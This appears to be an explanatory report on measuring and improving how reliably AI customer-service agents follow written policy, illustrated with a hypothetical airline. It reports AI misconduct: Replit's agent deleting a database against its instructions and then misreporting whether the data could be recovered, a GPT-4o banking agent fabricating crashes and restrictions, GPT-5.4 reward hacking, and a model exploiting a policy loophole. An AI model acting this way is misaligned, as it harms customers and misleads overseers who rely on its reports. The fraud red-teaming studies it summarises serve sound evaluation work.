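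Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4o completed 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt and 25 percent in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2 percent, so GPT-4o's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Chance still matters, though. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, another test of tool use, 22.5 percent of model-task pairs succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

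More repetition does not always make the average more certain. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write the variance of a measured success rate $\bar p$ as

$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per task and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, both example agents have a standard error of 3 points. Eight attempts reduce it to 1.1 points for the first agent but leave it at 3 for the second, whose results never change. Only more tasks help there, and Milletarì and Kundu add that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

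### What two years of new models improved

The broadest evidence comes from a Princeton paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known grading faults and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and reasoning.

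Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, and changed data formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for violations. They summarised the results with twelve metrics.

| Area | What the metrics cover | Change in newer models |
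|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar use of resources | Little improvement |
| Robustness (3) | Tool failures, changed formats, reworded instructions | Most models near the ceiling on the first two, wide variation on rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Match between confidence and accuracy, higher confidence in successes than in failures, and a score combining the two | Better match, mixed results on telling successes from failures |
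| Safety (2) | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations | Markedly fewer violations |

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent broke a constraint in about a third of tasks, and the most accurate in about 1 percent. This difference supports the view that better training removes compliance errors as well as ordinary ones. But wrong charges and refunds, the kind of error Larkfield fears most, remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

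Consistency scores are a reason not to rely on average gains. Outcome consistency for a task is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. The tracker's least accurate agent completed 16.7 percent of tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while the most accurate completed 80 percent and scored slightly higher, at 0.85. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

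Agents with fewer violations also did not reliably have milder ones. Six agents in the tracker avoided violations in at least 96 percent of tasks, but their harm scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.88, where 1 means no harm. These scores are based on few violations, and the scale is coarse. It gives a high-severity violation four times the weight of a low-severity one, while a wrong refund of €4,000 costs a hundred times as much as one of €40.

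Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent accurate enough never to fail would be reliable, but the agents they tested were far less accurate than that. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The study does not cover Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the trend may have changed since. It also used only one set-up per benchmark and relied on an AI judge to find violations, and Im's results showed that such judges easily miss a forbidden change. Like the other tests of finished models, the study cannot show which part of training reduced the violations.

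### Confidence as a warning signal

If an agent could recognise its own likely failures, a company could send those cases to employees. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, is not enough for this. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence in every case and succeeds in 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help identify the failures.

Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On the airline tasks, however, Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents were severely overconfident, with modest improvement in newer Claude models. For most models, setting aside the tasks in which the agent was least confident improved accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Larkfield would do better to choose cases for review by the amount at stake or the type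 of booking than by the agent's confidence.

An older result suggests that training after the text-prediction phase can weaken this signal. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before that training, but much less closely afterwards. The training included RLHF, but OpenAI did not isolate its effect. The later improvement suggests that this weakening is not inevitable, but the comparison is imperfect because the Princeton team asked agents to rate their confidence, while OpenAI used the probabilities that the model assigned to answers.

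### What a test without failures proves

Severe violations are now rare enough that a test may contain none. If an agent fails each independent case with probability $p$, it passes $n$ cases in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

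If a company sees no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 percent, so it cannot rule out 1,000 errors in a million cases. Ruling out more than ten in a million would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. Passing all 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study would leave a bound of 11 percent.

Tests that find no failures also make it hard to tell whether training has helped. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either the original or the fine-tuned model. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer.

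The bound assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the cases the agent will meet, so running one cancellation 3,000 times does not satisfy it. Even a random sample of 3,000 cancellations has only a 6 percent chance of including any of the executor cases described earlier, so an agent that mishandles all of them will usually pass.

Testing known exceptions separately takes far fewer tests than random sampling. If Larkfield writes 30 varied executor cases and the agent gets them all right, the upper bound on its error rate for such cases is 9.5 percent. A million cancellations include about 20 executors, so the agent would get at most about two of those cases wrong. A random sample would need about 1.6 million tests without an error to support an equally low bound. The estimate from the 30 cases holds only if they resemble real ones.

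### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Statistical methods can extend a small test, provided that certain assumptions hold. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model may answer the same message differently each time. For each test message, they estimate the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one message in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They found that, for the riskiest messages,

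$$-\ln Q(n) \approx a\,n^{-b}$$

They fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to larger $n$.

Suppose one in 100 of Larkfield's test messages has at least a 0.1 percent chance of drawing a false promise of a refund, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 percent chance. The left-hand side then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, one message in 10,000 has at least a 4.6 percent chance and one in 100,000 at least a 13 percent chance, so the forecast includes messages much riskier than any in the test.

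Jones and colleagues used 900 messages to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts like these are accurate enough to give warning but too rough for setting a budget. The method also assumes that test messages and real ones come from the same distribution, which is no longer true when a new refund deadline changes which messages are risky. The experiments mostly concerned requests for dangerous information and multiple-choice questions, and none tested agents handling refunds.

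Another approach makes the failure common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They draw $m$ answers $y_j$ from the altered model and estimate the original model's failure probability as

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{p(y_j)}{q(y_j)}\,h(y_j)$$

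where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of an answer under the original and altered models, and $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If 20 percent of the altered model's answers fail, and each of those is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is $0.2/2{,}000$, or one failure in 10,000.

This method, called importance sampling, matched direct measurement with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for sycophancy and invented facts. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A company should therefore test each costly case in many phrasings. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single replies from small models.

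ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, estimates how often a model fails in rare cases. It takes the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning, reverses and exaggerates it until failures become common, then measures the failure rate and extrapolates back. With about 1,000 labelled attempts, it estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. Of the other four, one was about an eighth of the measured rate and another was five times too high. A developer with models saved just before and just after RLHF could in principle use ALE to measure how that stage changed the rate of a rare failure. The evidence so far covers only one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code.

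Later work relaxes some of these requirements. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more of the budget to partly written answers that seem likely to fail. An estimate of zero is still suspect, because a method described in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) often finds no triggering input for the rarest events and so returns zero.

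Companies that rent a model usually cannot apply methods that need its weights, but they can replay their own conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI by having a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and counting 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among kinds whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. Most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, though one was 21 times too low. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds.

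The study left out business customers' traffic, and replaying one reply does not show what an agent would do over a whole case. The bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before releasing them, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these tests catch failed tool calls. But tools that would change records return invented responses in the simulation, so the tests cannot show what those changes would do to the bank's systems.

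### Customers who look for the failure

Error rates from ordinary conversations are also a poor guide to how often a system will fail when people try to make it fail. If a fraudster has a 5 percent chance of getting an improper refund on each attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. Someone who finds a method that works can then repeat it, so a rare failure can become common.

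*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models as agents for a simulated bank, using the 698 policy documents from the τ-Knowledge tasks. In 107 scenarios, a caller played by GPT-5.4 Nano tried to take over an account, dispute genuine payments, move laundered money or commit another kind of fraud. The agent passed if it responded safely and avoided every prohibited action and disclosure. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 64.5 percent of the scenarios, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9 percent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3 percent and gpt-oss-120b 49.5 percent.

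The hardest cases involved money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts. No agent passed more than two of the nine. Some scenarios depend on what the caller said earlier. For example, the bank may allow a transfer between two accounts with the same owner, but the agent must refuse it once the caller has admitted that the money is someone else's payroll. An agent that checks only the latest request will miss that admission.

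These results come from tests that supplied the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to search for the documents, its score fell from 64.5 to 51.0 percent. Poor search can therefore weaken fraud protection as well as ordinary service.

The results are preliminary. Each agent had one attempt per scenario, and GPT-5.4 Nano served as both caller and judge. The test had no legitimate customers, so an agent could have scored well by refusing too much. Pai and Xian work for LeanMCP, which supplies software for agents. The test is evidence that a policy in the prompt does not stop determined fraud, but it does not rank the models reliably or measure how much money a bank would lose.

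A failure rate under attack also differs from the failure rate across all customers, because it counts only conversations in which someone attacks. If one Larkfield caller in 10,000 attempts fraud and half of those attempts succeed, the airline has 50 fraud losses per million conversations. These would barely change its average score, yet each could cost far more than an ordinary mistake.

### Air Canada, Replit and GPT-5.4

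Documented incidents show how costly individual failures can be, but they rarely reveal the cause. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose from the refund policy, mentioned earlier, that the airline's chatbot invented. A customer asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the chatbot told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to attend a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its policy excluded claims after travel. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defence and ordered the airline to pay damages.

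The sum was small, but the chatbot could have given the same false answer to any bereaved customer who asked. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The false answer may have come from a language model, an outdated document or a badly written script, so the case is not evidence about RLHF.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database. Its instructions forbade changes, but it had the technical access to make them. According to The Working Prototype's newsletter *build for reliability*, the agent then gave a false answer about whether the data could be recovered. The newsletter does not establish why the model issued the command, but withholding permission to delete would have prevented the loss whatever the reason.

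In the best-documented case from 2026, Williams and colleagues predicted, before measuring GPT-5.4's live traffic, that a behaviour they call "calculator hacking" would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the forecasting error to differences between the replay used for the prediction and the live product. They classify the behaviour as reward hacking, meaning the model exploits a flaw in what its training rewarded, but they do not say that the flaw lay in human preferences. The study measured how often the behaviour occurred among ChatGPT users and reports no financial harm.

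The Air Canada and Replit reports describe serious failures but omit how many conversations or tasks went well, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from them. The GPT-5.4 figures include an error rate but not what the errors cost. A company needs both to calculate its expected loss, and it may lack both for its rarest errors.

An approval threshold can still limit the damage. Suppose that error-free tests cannot rule out up to 1,000 wrong refunds per million cancellations, and that Larkfield's payment check requires an employee to approve any refund above €1,000. If employees catch every wrong refund they review, wrong refunds cannot cost more than €1 million per million cancellations. Lowering the threshold to €200 would cut that maximum to €200,000, but employees would have more refunds to review. The threshold would not stop the agent from cancelling the wrong group booking, so the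 cancellation tool needs its own approval rule.

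## What happens when the written policy is incomplete or wrong

Training, prompting and external checks can all reproduce a faulty rule exactly. Larkfield's June update, for example, leaves out flights that the airline itself cancels. Suppose Larkfield cancels a flight ten hours before departure. Raters who work from the June text will prefer the transcript that offers the passenger a credit instead of the refund she is owed, and a program written from that text will reward it. An agent with the text in its prompt will offer the credit. If the agent tries to pay the refund anyway, the payment check will block it because the cancellation came ten hours before departure and there is no doctor's certificate.

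Better compliance can't fix this. Suppose that the text is wrong in a share $g$ of cases, that the agent follows the text with probability $q$, and that departing from the text gives the right result only where the text is wrong. The error rate is then

$$g\,q + (1-g)(1-q)$$

With $g = 0.02$, raising $q$ from 0.9 to 1 lowers the error rate from 11.6 to 2 percent. Following the text more reliably is therefore worthwhile overall, but it raises the error rate on the faulty cases from 90 to 100 percent. The remaining errors will persist until someone corrects the rule.

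### Obeying the text and still being wrong

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, give this problem a formal definition. They treat a policy as a function that takes a situation $s$ and a proposed action $a$ and returns "permit" or "deny". The specified policy, $\psi_{\text{spec}}$, is the one the documents express. The required policy, $\psi_{\text{req}}$, is the one the organisation actually needs. The specification gap is the set of cases where they differ:

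$$\text{Gap} = \{(s,a) : \psi_{\text{spec}}(s,a) \neq \psi_{\text{req}}(s,a)\}$$

An agent commits an execution failure when it breaks the written rules, and an alignment failure when following those rules makes it violate the required policy. Better search and reasoning can reduce execution failures but not alignment failures.

The main example is τ-bench's airline policy, which lets the agent offer $50 per passenger to an eligible customer who complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation". In one test, a Silver member with three passengers complains about a delay and declines any change. Under the literal wording, she gets nothing, but the expected answer is a $150 certificate. Choi and colleagues conclude that the drafter accidentally tied compensation to wanting to change the booking. Their corrected rule requires only a confirmed delay and a customer with Silver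 or Gold status or travel insurance.

The example also shows a weakness in the definition. An agent that sends no certificate has taken no forbidden action under either policy, because permitting an action doesn't make it mandatory. A company that wants to find the gaps in its policy needs to list what the agent must do as well as what it may do.

### Learning the rule from a developer's corrections

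Choi and colleagues looked for gaps in τ-bench tasks that four leading models consistently failed. They found four, which they sorted into three classes:

- **Ambiguous scope.** The airline policy says that insurance covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the answer key also accepts others, such as a work conflict.
- **A missing exception.** The retail policy allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, so a customer can't swap a broken chair for an identical one. The airline policy forbids changing the destination, even from one New York airport to another.
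- **A false dependency.** This is the delay compensation rule.

The gaps affected ten tasks. The researchers wrote three variants of each, 30 in all: a simpler one, one with a different customer or product, and a more complicated one. The agent attempted the variants immediately after the original task. After each task, simulated developer feedback included a pass or fail and an explanation of what the agent should have done. A second model then revised stored notes on what each tool may do, and the agent could consult them in later conversations.

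The table shows the percentage of variants solved in a single attempt. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory reuse successful attempts, while ReasoningBank also learns from failures.

| Memory method | Gemini 3 Pro, airline | Claude Opus 4.5, airline | Gemini 3 Pro, retail | Claude Opus 4.5, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30 | 31 | 47 |
| Synapse | 2 | 33 | 36 | 27 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 1 | 31 | 39 | 30 |
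| ReasoningBank | 23 | 45 | 64 | 45 |
| PolicyBank | 74 | 72 | 83 | 78 |

Only two of the three existing memory methods had the "near-zero" success that Choi and colleagues report, and only with Gemini on airline tasks. PolicyBank was clearly the best in every column. Its success on the original tasks stayed the same or rose slightly, so the new notes did no visible harm there.

PolicyBank's headline result, closing up to 82 percent of the gap to a human oracle, also comes from Gemini on airline tasks. The oracle was an agent given a correction written by the researchers, and it solved 90 percent of the variants. PolicyBank raised the success rate from 1 to 74 percent, or 73 of the possible 89 points. When the agent had to succeed in all four attempts, PolicyBank scored 48 percent and the oracle 87 percent, so PolicyBank closed only 55 percent of the gap.

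Much of the gain depends on the explanations in the feedback. With only a pass or fail as feedback, Gemini solved 31 percent of the airline variants once and none of them four times out of four. An explanation such as "compensation should be offered regardless of modification intent" comes close to stating the missing rule. The note-writing model's instructions also included an insurance example that closely matches one of the tested gaps, and that gap accounts for 9 of the 21 airline variants. PolicyBank is therefore good evidence that an agent can apply a correction to similar cases, but weaker evidence that it can work out what is wrong with a policy.

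### Whether the answer key reveals the true rule

The experiment assumes that when τ-bench's answer key contradicts the written policy, the key shows what the airline really wants. The airline is invented, so nobody can confirm this. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that other users of the benchmark would treat such contradictions as annotation errors. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* does, and the faulty keys it excludes include some that issue certificates "without required preconditions", as the delay compensation key appears to do.

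Some of the gaps look more like mistakes than others. A shop that exchanges a chair for a different model but refuses to replace a broken one has probably forgotten an exception. But an airline could deliberately reserve compensation for customers who are about to cancel, and insurance often covers only listed reasons. The study also describes the insurance rule inconsistently. One version covers "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", another covers any reason the customer states, and in one variant the agent should accept a "change of plans". An agent can't converge on the true requirement if the researchers haven't decided what it is.

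All four gaps also make the written policy too strict, so every correction teaches the agent to allow more. A policy that is too lenient can cost a company more, and customers have little reason to report it. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) mentions a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline policy to reach a technically valid but unintended result. PolicyBank's results don't show whether developer feedback would close such a loophole without also blocking legitimate requests.

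The experiment therefore measures how well an agent adopts a new ruling from someone it trusts. That ability is useful to a company, provided the ruling is right. If an answer key is wrong, using it as an outcome reward would train the model to break a sound policy.

### Rules that leave the answer open

A policy can also be too vague to have a single correct reading. Borkakoty and colleagues took ambiguities from Amazon's real return policy, such as what counts as "unused", and built 40 return requests around them. They combined each request with ten customer personalities to make 400 scenarios, then ran four models on all of them. The possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a denial and a transfer to an employee.

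All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2 percent of scenarios. Part of this disagreement is random, because repeated runs of a single model agreed only 28.6 percent (gpt-oss-120b) to 69.5 percent (GPT-4.1) of the time. But it also stems partly from unclear text, since two people who judged which outcomes were plausible for ten of the tasks disagreed substantially too.

When a policy is ambiguous, the agent's manner can affect its decisions. Agents told to be very helpful denied fewer requests than agents told to be direct, a modest but statistically significant difference. Preference training also shapes an agent's manner, so it could in principle shift refund decisions in the same way, although the study didn't test this. Replacing each ambiguous clause with a definite rule raised the average policy-adherence score by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Companies would therefore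 do better to start by defining terms such as "unused" than by training an agent to guess what they mean.

A company can look for missing rules by checking whether its past decisions follow from its current written policy. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) did this for three tasks in *AppSci-Bench*, their test of how well models build business agents. One model split the supplied documents into single rules, each with a quotation that the researchers checked against the source. A second model read the rules, the facts of a case and the correct label, and judged whether the label followed from the rules, contradicted them or concerned something they did not cover. The researchers then repeated the judgment after removing the rules the label seemed to need and, as a control, after removing the same number of rules at random.

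| Task | Cases | Labels that follow from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging faulty supplier invoices | 60 | 59 (98%) |
| Summarising customer calls | 50 | 34 (68%) |
| Finding policy violations in contracts | 50 | 28 (56%) |

The contract labels came from an existing legal dataset whose definitions were broader than those in the supplied policy, so an agent could apply the policy perfectly and still lose points on many contracts. The percentages are rough because the judge had access to the correct label and could produce a false justification for it, which would hide gaps in the policy. A badly extracted rule could also make a gap appear where none existed. Larkfield could use the same method to find suspicious clauses, but an employee would have to confirm each finding.

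Many missing rules exist only in employees' heads. In AppSci-Bench, a model had to interview a simulated business user to learn what the agent should do. Claude Opus 5, the best model at this, obtained 65 percent of the relevant requirements, while human participants obtained 83 percent. When models were given the full specification instead, their scores rose by 7 to 20 points in four comparisons, although these differences weren't tested for statistical significance.

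### Inventing an excuse

Instructions can also conflict so badly that no honest reply satisfies all of them. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) begins with an incident at J.P. Morgan. A test version of a banking agent, running on GPT-4o, had correctly refused to show billing data before an identity check. When the user threatened that the connection would "die", the agent replied three times in a row with a fabricated software crash, complete with memory addresses. It resumed normal service when the user offered a passcode.

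In controlled tests, a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer while software blocked the customer's main request, such as seeing a bill. Pressure levels 0 to 8 gradually removed the agent's options for responding honestly. Level 5 removed the billing data and stopped the agent from stepping out of its role, and level 7 also forbade it to take back earlier claims.

The researchers counted no fabrications in 420 turns at levels 0 to 4, although they also describe the agent citing nonexistent "audit restrictions" at level 4. They then ran eight sessions of 60 turns each, four at level 5 and four at level 7. Six of the eight sessions contained fabrications, which appeared in 14 of 240 turns at level 5 and 71 of 240 at level 7. In one conversation, the agent blamed a slow hand-off between two systems, although its instructions described only a loading screen.

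The researchers inserted the customer's real balance at different points. The agent used it if it had not yet made anything up, but ignored it after several fabricated replies. This pattern comes from only six trials, each run once.

The set-up also encouraged fabrication. Level 2 permits "plausible explanations", level 3 hints at invented obstacles and level 7 supplies examples. Since each level adds instructions, the agent in the long sessions had apparently been allowed to make excuses. These hints alone didn't produce fabrication at levels 2 and 3, so removing the honest alternatives probably mattered too. But Rodríguez and colleagues write that fabrication is the only response that satisfies all the constraints at level 7, so an agent that fabricates there may just be following its instructions.

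They also conclude that RLHF suppresses this behaviour but can't eliminate it. The study doesn't measure either effect, because it tested only the finished GPT-4o and no version without preference training. They suggest that training for consistency makes the agent stand by what it has already said, but they didn't vary that training either. A fair test would give the same conflicting instructions to copies of one model with and without preference training, and to a third copy trained with raters who preferred the agent to admit when it couldn't help. If the third copy stopped inventing excuses, the problem would lie in what the raters rewarded rather than in preference training itself.

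At level 5, agents in four of five banking roles made up excuses. The exception was the compliance officer, whose formal manner allowed replies such as "I am not authorised to comment". Larkfield should likewise always let its agent say that it can't complete a request and pass the case on. It also helps if a payment check returns its reason, because the agent can then tell the customer something true.

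### Asking, refusing or passing the case on

Agents often fail to stop even when they are allowed to. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

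The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly handled both the clear and the flawed version of a task in 59.5 percent of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. When the flaw was a conflict between constraints, the models completed an average of 90 percent of the clear versions but stopped in only 41 percent of the contradictory ones. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem emerged partway through a task, the agent had already seen the evidence in 74 percent of the failures and continued anyway. Gaps in company documents also reduce performance. In tests by Devanathan and colleagues, agents lost a median of 15 points when decisive clauses were deleted.

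Models that were good at tasks were not necessarily good at stopping. Newer Claude models improved at stopping by 13 points and newer Gemini models by 22, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at stopping. The study ran each task once per model and doesn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Its trends suggest that training can teach restraint but doesn't do so automatically, though they don't show which stage of training made the difference.

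The reward has to make stopping worthwhile. Suppose that a correct action earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and passing the case to an employee earns $u$. An agent that has a probability $p$ of being right gains by escalating only when $p < u$. If the reward counts every escalation as a failure, then $u = 0$ and guessing is always at least as good. A company can derive a better value from its costs. If a wrong action costs $C$, a review costs $c$ and the employee always decides correctly, then

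$$u = 1 - \frac{c}{C}$$

If a review costs €5 and a mistake could cost €400, $u$ is about 0.99, so the agent should escalate unless it is almost certain. If the mistake could cost only €10, $u$ is 0.5. Preference training could teach the same behaviour if raters knew these costs.

Such a reward works only if the agent can recognise its own uncertainty, and customer-service agents have been badly overconfident. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) therefore recommends that the company decide in advance which tools or actions are high-impact, instead of letting the model guess from the wording of a request. It also recommends that approval requests name the exact action and its details, because people click through vague warnings.

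### Who may settle the rule

When a policy lacks a rule for a case, the agent needs a decision from someone with authority over the policy. A customer can supply missing facts, such as which of two bookings she wants to cancel, but she can't decide whether the airline owes her a refund. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard for handing work between people and agents. The agent gives its reason for stopping, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority, and the system uses that reason to send the case to a suitable person. The company can then tell from frequent stops that a policy is unclear.

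The protocol also lets an agent ask an employee a quick question and use a default answer if nobody replies in time. This is reasonable for a choice that the company can undo. For a disputed refund, the default should be to wait, since otherwise the agent could settle a question of policy just because nobody replied.

PolicyBank relies on a "trusted developer or QA engineer" for corrections, but that person may know how the software should behave and still have no authority over refunds. If the developer misjudges one case, the mistake will stay in the notes and affect later cases. At Larkfield, an employee could pay the passenger whose flight the airline cancelled, while the head of customer policy decides whether all passengers in that situation should be paid. Until that decision is made, the agent should escalate similar cases rather than generalise from the first.

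After that decision, Larkfield has to correct the text, the training labels, the test answers and the payment check together. In the check, it can add a condition $k$ that is true when the airline cancelled the flight:

$$\text{allow} = (h \ge 72 \;\lor\; m \;\lor\; k)\;\land\;(a \le 1000 \;\lor\; e)$$

Correcting an error in a policy, unlike an ordinary policy change, also means fixing decisions already made under it. The refunds Larkfield paid in May under the 24-hour rule were right at the time, but the credits it gave passengers on cancelled flights in June were wrong from the start, so it has to find those passengers and pay them.
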